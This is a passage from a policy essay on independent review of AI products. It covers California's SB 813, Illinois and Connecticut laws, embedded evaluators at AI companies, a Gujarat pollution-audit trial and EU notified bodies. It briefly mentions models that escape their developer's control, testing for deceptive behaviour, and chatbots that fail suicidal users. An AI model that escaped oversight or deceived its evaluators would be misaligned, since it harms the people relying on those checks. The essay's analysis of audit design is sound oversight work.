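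The bill stalled in May 2025 and returned the following January, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By June 2026 the bill had also dropped the presumption and proposed a seven-member state commission instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) explains that the commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with the law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. That was a reasonable objection to the commission working alone, but specialist working groups could have supplied the expertise it lacked. The final bill kept the working groups and dropped the commission and its two standards.

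### What the signed law does

The text of the law is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and set up procedures for suspending or removing one. It has to consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation, and explain its methods;
- has enough technical expertise;
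- manages conflicts of interest;
- is free of the assessed company's control when it reaches its conclusions.

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company can still choose which IVO assesses it.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance and funding. It does not have to disclose how many systems it assessed or how many did badly, though adding those two numbers would take almost no work. Without them, an IVO that had never given anyone a bad result could still file a satisfactory report, and legislators would have no reason to ask questions.

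The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. If an AI system harms someone, the fact that it had an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The wording refers only to the fact that an audit took place and does not specify how much weight its result should carry. A company would cite a favourable audit, and a victim's family could presumably cite an unfavourable one. The rule is close to the position the Consumer Attorneys of California took in 2025, when they opposed the immunity and said courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

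An IVO's approval will therefore be valuable mainly if customers ask for it. A school district might refuse to buy a tutoring chatbot without one, or an insurer might charge less for a product that has one. Someone who downloads a free companion app has much less bargaining power.

A related law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. If it takes effect in time, the ban in Adam's Law on financial ties between a chatbot company and its auditor will not apply. Audits of companion chatbots will then presumably depend on AB 1405 to guard against such ties.

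### Which measures reach deployed products

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo review | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | AI systems and models, including those in use |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Nobody | Models, along with how and where people use them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk |
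| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |

The measures that require review apply to the most powerful underlying models, and those that could cover a chatbot or hiring program in use are voluntary. The exceptions are Adam's Law and New York City's hiring audits, which each cover one kind of product.

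Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has complied. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. As in California, the company pays the auditor, but the payment does not depend on the audit's result.

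The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot encouraged 51 teenagers to kill themselves in 51 separate conversations, this would not count as a catastrophic risk, so the audit would have no reason to cover it, even if the auditor had examined the model the chatbot ran on.

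Illinois requires a company to publish a copy of the auditor's report, along with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, whereas California's Adam's Law gives the public only a summary. The company decides what to redact from the published copy, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

Connecticut's pilot comes closer to reviewing products. Fathom, which also supported this measure, says the verifiers will assess AI products against safety standards set by the state. However, according to OLR (2026), an analysis by the Connecticut legislature's research office, each applicant proposes its own definition of an acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets it will use. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five applicants and may reject a weak standard, but it does not have to write a better one.

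The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. A verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, intended use or deployment context. A company that moved a homework chatbot into mental health support could therefore need a new assessment even if the model stayed the same.

Connecticut also limits the use of verification in court more carefully than California does. A company can cite its verification only when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, and only for the specific harm the verifier examined, so a data security certificate would not help in a case about suicide. The company also loses the right to cite it if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It can never use the certificate against the state. These terms give companies some reward for taking part and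 still let injured people sue, which makes them a good replacement for the immunity California dropped.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only fifteen months after it starts. By then the department may know whether companies want to take part, but it is unlikely to know whether verified products harm fewer people.

The federal proposals resemble the Illinois law, except that the government would license the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. The protection makes some sense, because one large judgment could bankrupt a small IVO. However, a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence, so the licensing authority would have to check its work.

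### One service, one version, one use

Kalkar and colleagues published their analysis in November 2026, when most of these measures were in place or under discussion. They argue that a verifier should assess a defined service or decision process, and that nobody should treat its finding as approval of a company, brand or model family.

Before testing, the reviewer would record the system's version, components and permitted uses, the people it affects, and which decisions humans still make. The finding would apply only within those limits and would need renewing if the model or its use changed. A finding about one customer's use would not automatically cover another customer's use of the same model, because a chatbot that helps adults practise Spanish may work badly as a counsellor for fifteen-year-olds.

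Waymo's school-bus fault, which followed an update, and Tay's failure after Xiaoice's success both support this. The difficulty is the number of reviews. If 500 companies built products on one model and its developer replaced the model every two months, reviewing each product after each replacement would require 3,000 reviews a year.

Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this by requiring independent review only for riskier uses, judged by factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and how vulnerable the users are. Reviewers could also share work. One could test each new version of the model for common faults, and the others could concentrate on what is different about a particular product. The tutoring company's reviewer would then spend its time on children's conversations instead of repeating a general test of the model's honesty.

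The analysis's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a broader remit for IVOs would probably create work for organizations like theirs. This is a reason to look closely at the cost of the institutions they recommend, though their argument about changing systems doesn't depend on it.

### Access, disputes and publication

A reviewer of a deployed product often needs evidence from two companies. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer has whatever complaints and records of use have been kept. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. The state's auditor general did not receive complete and timely data. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share information with reviewers of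 products built on their models.

Under the proposal, the reviewer would begin with a written plan setting out the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. The body that designates IVOs would check that the request was proportionate. The company could object and offer other evidence, and if the two sides could not agree, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of other IVOs, and any remaining disagreement would stay on the record.

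New York's hiring auditors and California's regulators could not be sure they had seen everything, and binding decisions about access would solve that problem. But the procedure could be slow, and a company could spend two months disputing access to a model and then replace the model. Strict deadlines would help. So would letting the reviewer report that it had too little evidence, as Kalkar and colleagues already propose.

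They would divide the results among several audiences:

- The assessed company and the designating body would get the full report, as would a regulator or court that needed it to enforce a correction.
- A company that used someone else's model would get the findings about its own product, without the developer's trade secrets.
- Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous results from many reviews.
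- The public would get a statement of what the reviewer had examined, the overall result and its limitations.

The required section on limitations is useful because a company's own summary may leave out what nobody tested. But a parent would learn little from the overall result. If a chatbot failed to offer help in 3 percent of test conversations about suicide, it is hard to see why that figure should be a trade secret. The public statement should include such failure rates unless publishing them would help someone misuse the product.

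### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised its evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the discussions, said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time.

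The companies' fear is understandable, because an evaluator with this much access could learn training methods that were expensive to develop. But another person told Reuters that such secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, the way a company trained its model to refuse dangerous requests might be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of how easily the refusals could fail. Staff would also find it harder to speak frankly with observers present. The ban on working for two companies at once would make an evaluator more dependent on its one client.

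An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, signed by more than 100 people, had set out stricter conditions on 18 September. Evaluators would have full editorial control, and companies could request only temporary redactions, for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators could talk to staff one to one and go directly to the company's board. They would also have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and some assurance of funding after an unflattering report.

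Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessment results. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. This is harder to reconcile with the forum's conditions, which rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the company. Accenture had announced a large partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to its own customers.

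OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations, but argued the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. He hoped this first phase would lead to that access.

These arrangements mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so the public will probably learn little from them about how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. One of their methods could still be useful for consumer products. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. For instance, if a company claimed that its chatbot always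 offers help when a user describes a plan for suicide, an evaluator could disprove the claim with a single conversation in which the chatbot failed to do so.

### Who should pay the reviewer

Kalkar and colleagues do not want companies to choose their reviewers. The law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund, based on how much reviewing they were likely to need. A separate administrator would invite bids from reviewers, reject those without the right skills, then compare prices and divide up the work. A company could object to a reviewer who had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original reviewers could block. Unlike Meta's payments to the Oversight Board, the fees would not depend on a company's willingness to keep paying.

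There is unusually good evidence for part of this idea, from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year randomized trial involving 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

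1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the readings.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for readings that closely matched the repeat measurements.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what result they needed. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with better ones.

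Pollution also fell modestly at the plants under the new system, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because of reductions at the plants that polluted most. The result shows that honest audits can change what companies do, at least where a regulator can punish them for a bad result. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, whereas an IVO's bad report under SB 813 has no automatic consequence.

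The trial suggests that California's ban on result-based fees is too weak, because a company that can hire a different verifier next year doesn't need to offer a bonus for a good report. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool or the repeat measurements.

Smoke is also easier to measure consistently than conversation. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but the clinicians who rated chatbot responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another. If the administrator paid reviewers for agreeing with a second reviewer, it could punish honest differences of opinion. It could instead check whether the first reviewer had carried out the promised tests and recorded the answers correctly. But a reviewer of AI systems may also produce a flattering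 report without recording anything falsely, by choosing easy tests, so the second reviewer would have to be free to design its own.

The number of reviews matters too. Suppose the administrator repeats one review in ten, and a repeat exposes a false pass 80 percent of the time. Each false pass then has an 8 percent chance of discovery. The chance of catching a reviewer who gives ten of them is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57, or 57 percent.

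A reviewer who gives only one undeserved pass, to a very important client, would go undetected 92 percent of the time. Gujarat had hundreds of industrial plants, but only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, and few organizations can test them. The administrator should therefore repeat a large share of the most important reviews. Random assignment would also be less effective with only three qualified reviewers, who might all hope to work for the same company later.

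### The European Union's notified bodies

The European Union has used private reviewers for decades. Its member states designate organizations, called notified bodies, to check whether certain products, such as medical devices and lifts, meet EU requirements before sale. The manufacturer usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies too, but most chatbots will never need one. The Act's strictest product rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, and ordinary chatbots are not classed as high-risk. Their providers mainly have to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act also bans certain manipulative practices, including some that exploit children's vulnerabilities, but does not require an outside reviewer to check for them before release.

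Even high-risk systems often do not need outside assessment. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but its provider may assess it internally and declare that it complies. The main exception on the list is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which need assessment by a notified body if the provider has not fully applied recognized technical standards. AI that is part of a product already subject to outside checks must go through those checks. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would therefore normally need a notified body's approval as a medical device, while one sold as a friend would not. The American distinction between medical and wellness chatbots has much the same effect.

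The high-risk rules have also been delayed. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including testing for systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluation in many cases, but as in Illinois, this covers the model and not every product that runs on it.

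The Act handles changes more practically than Kalkar and colleagues do. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial when the provider described them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This resembles the FDA's change control plans and has the same weakness with unforeseen side effects, but it would spare reviewers many of the 3,000 reviews a year.

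Notified bodies can also miss fraud when they announce their inspections. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The inspectors announced their visits, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. The EU's 2017 rules on medical devices now require some unannounced inspections. Reviewers could test chatbots unannounced at very little cost by using ordinary user accounts that the company does not know about.
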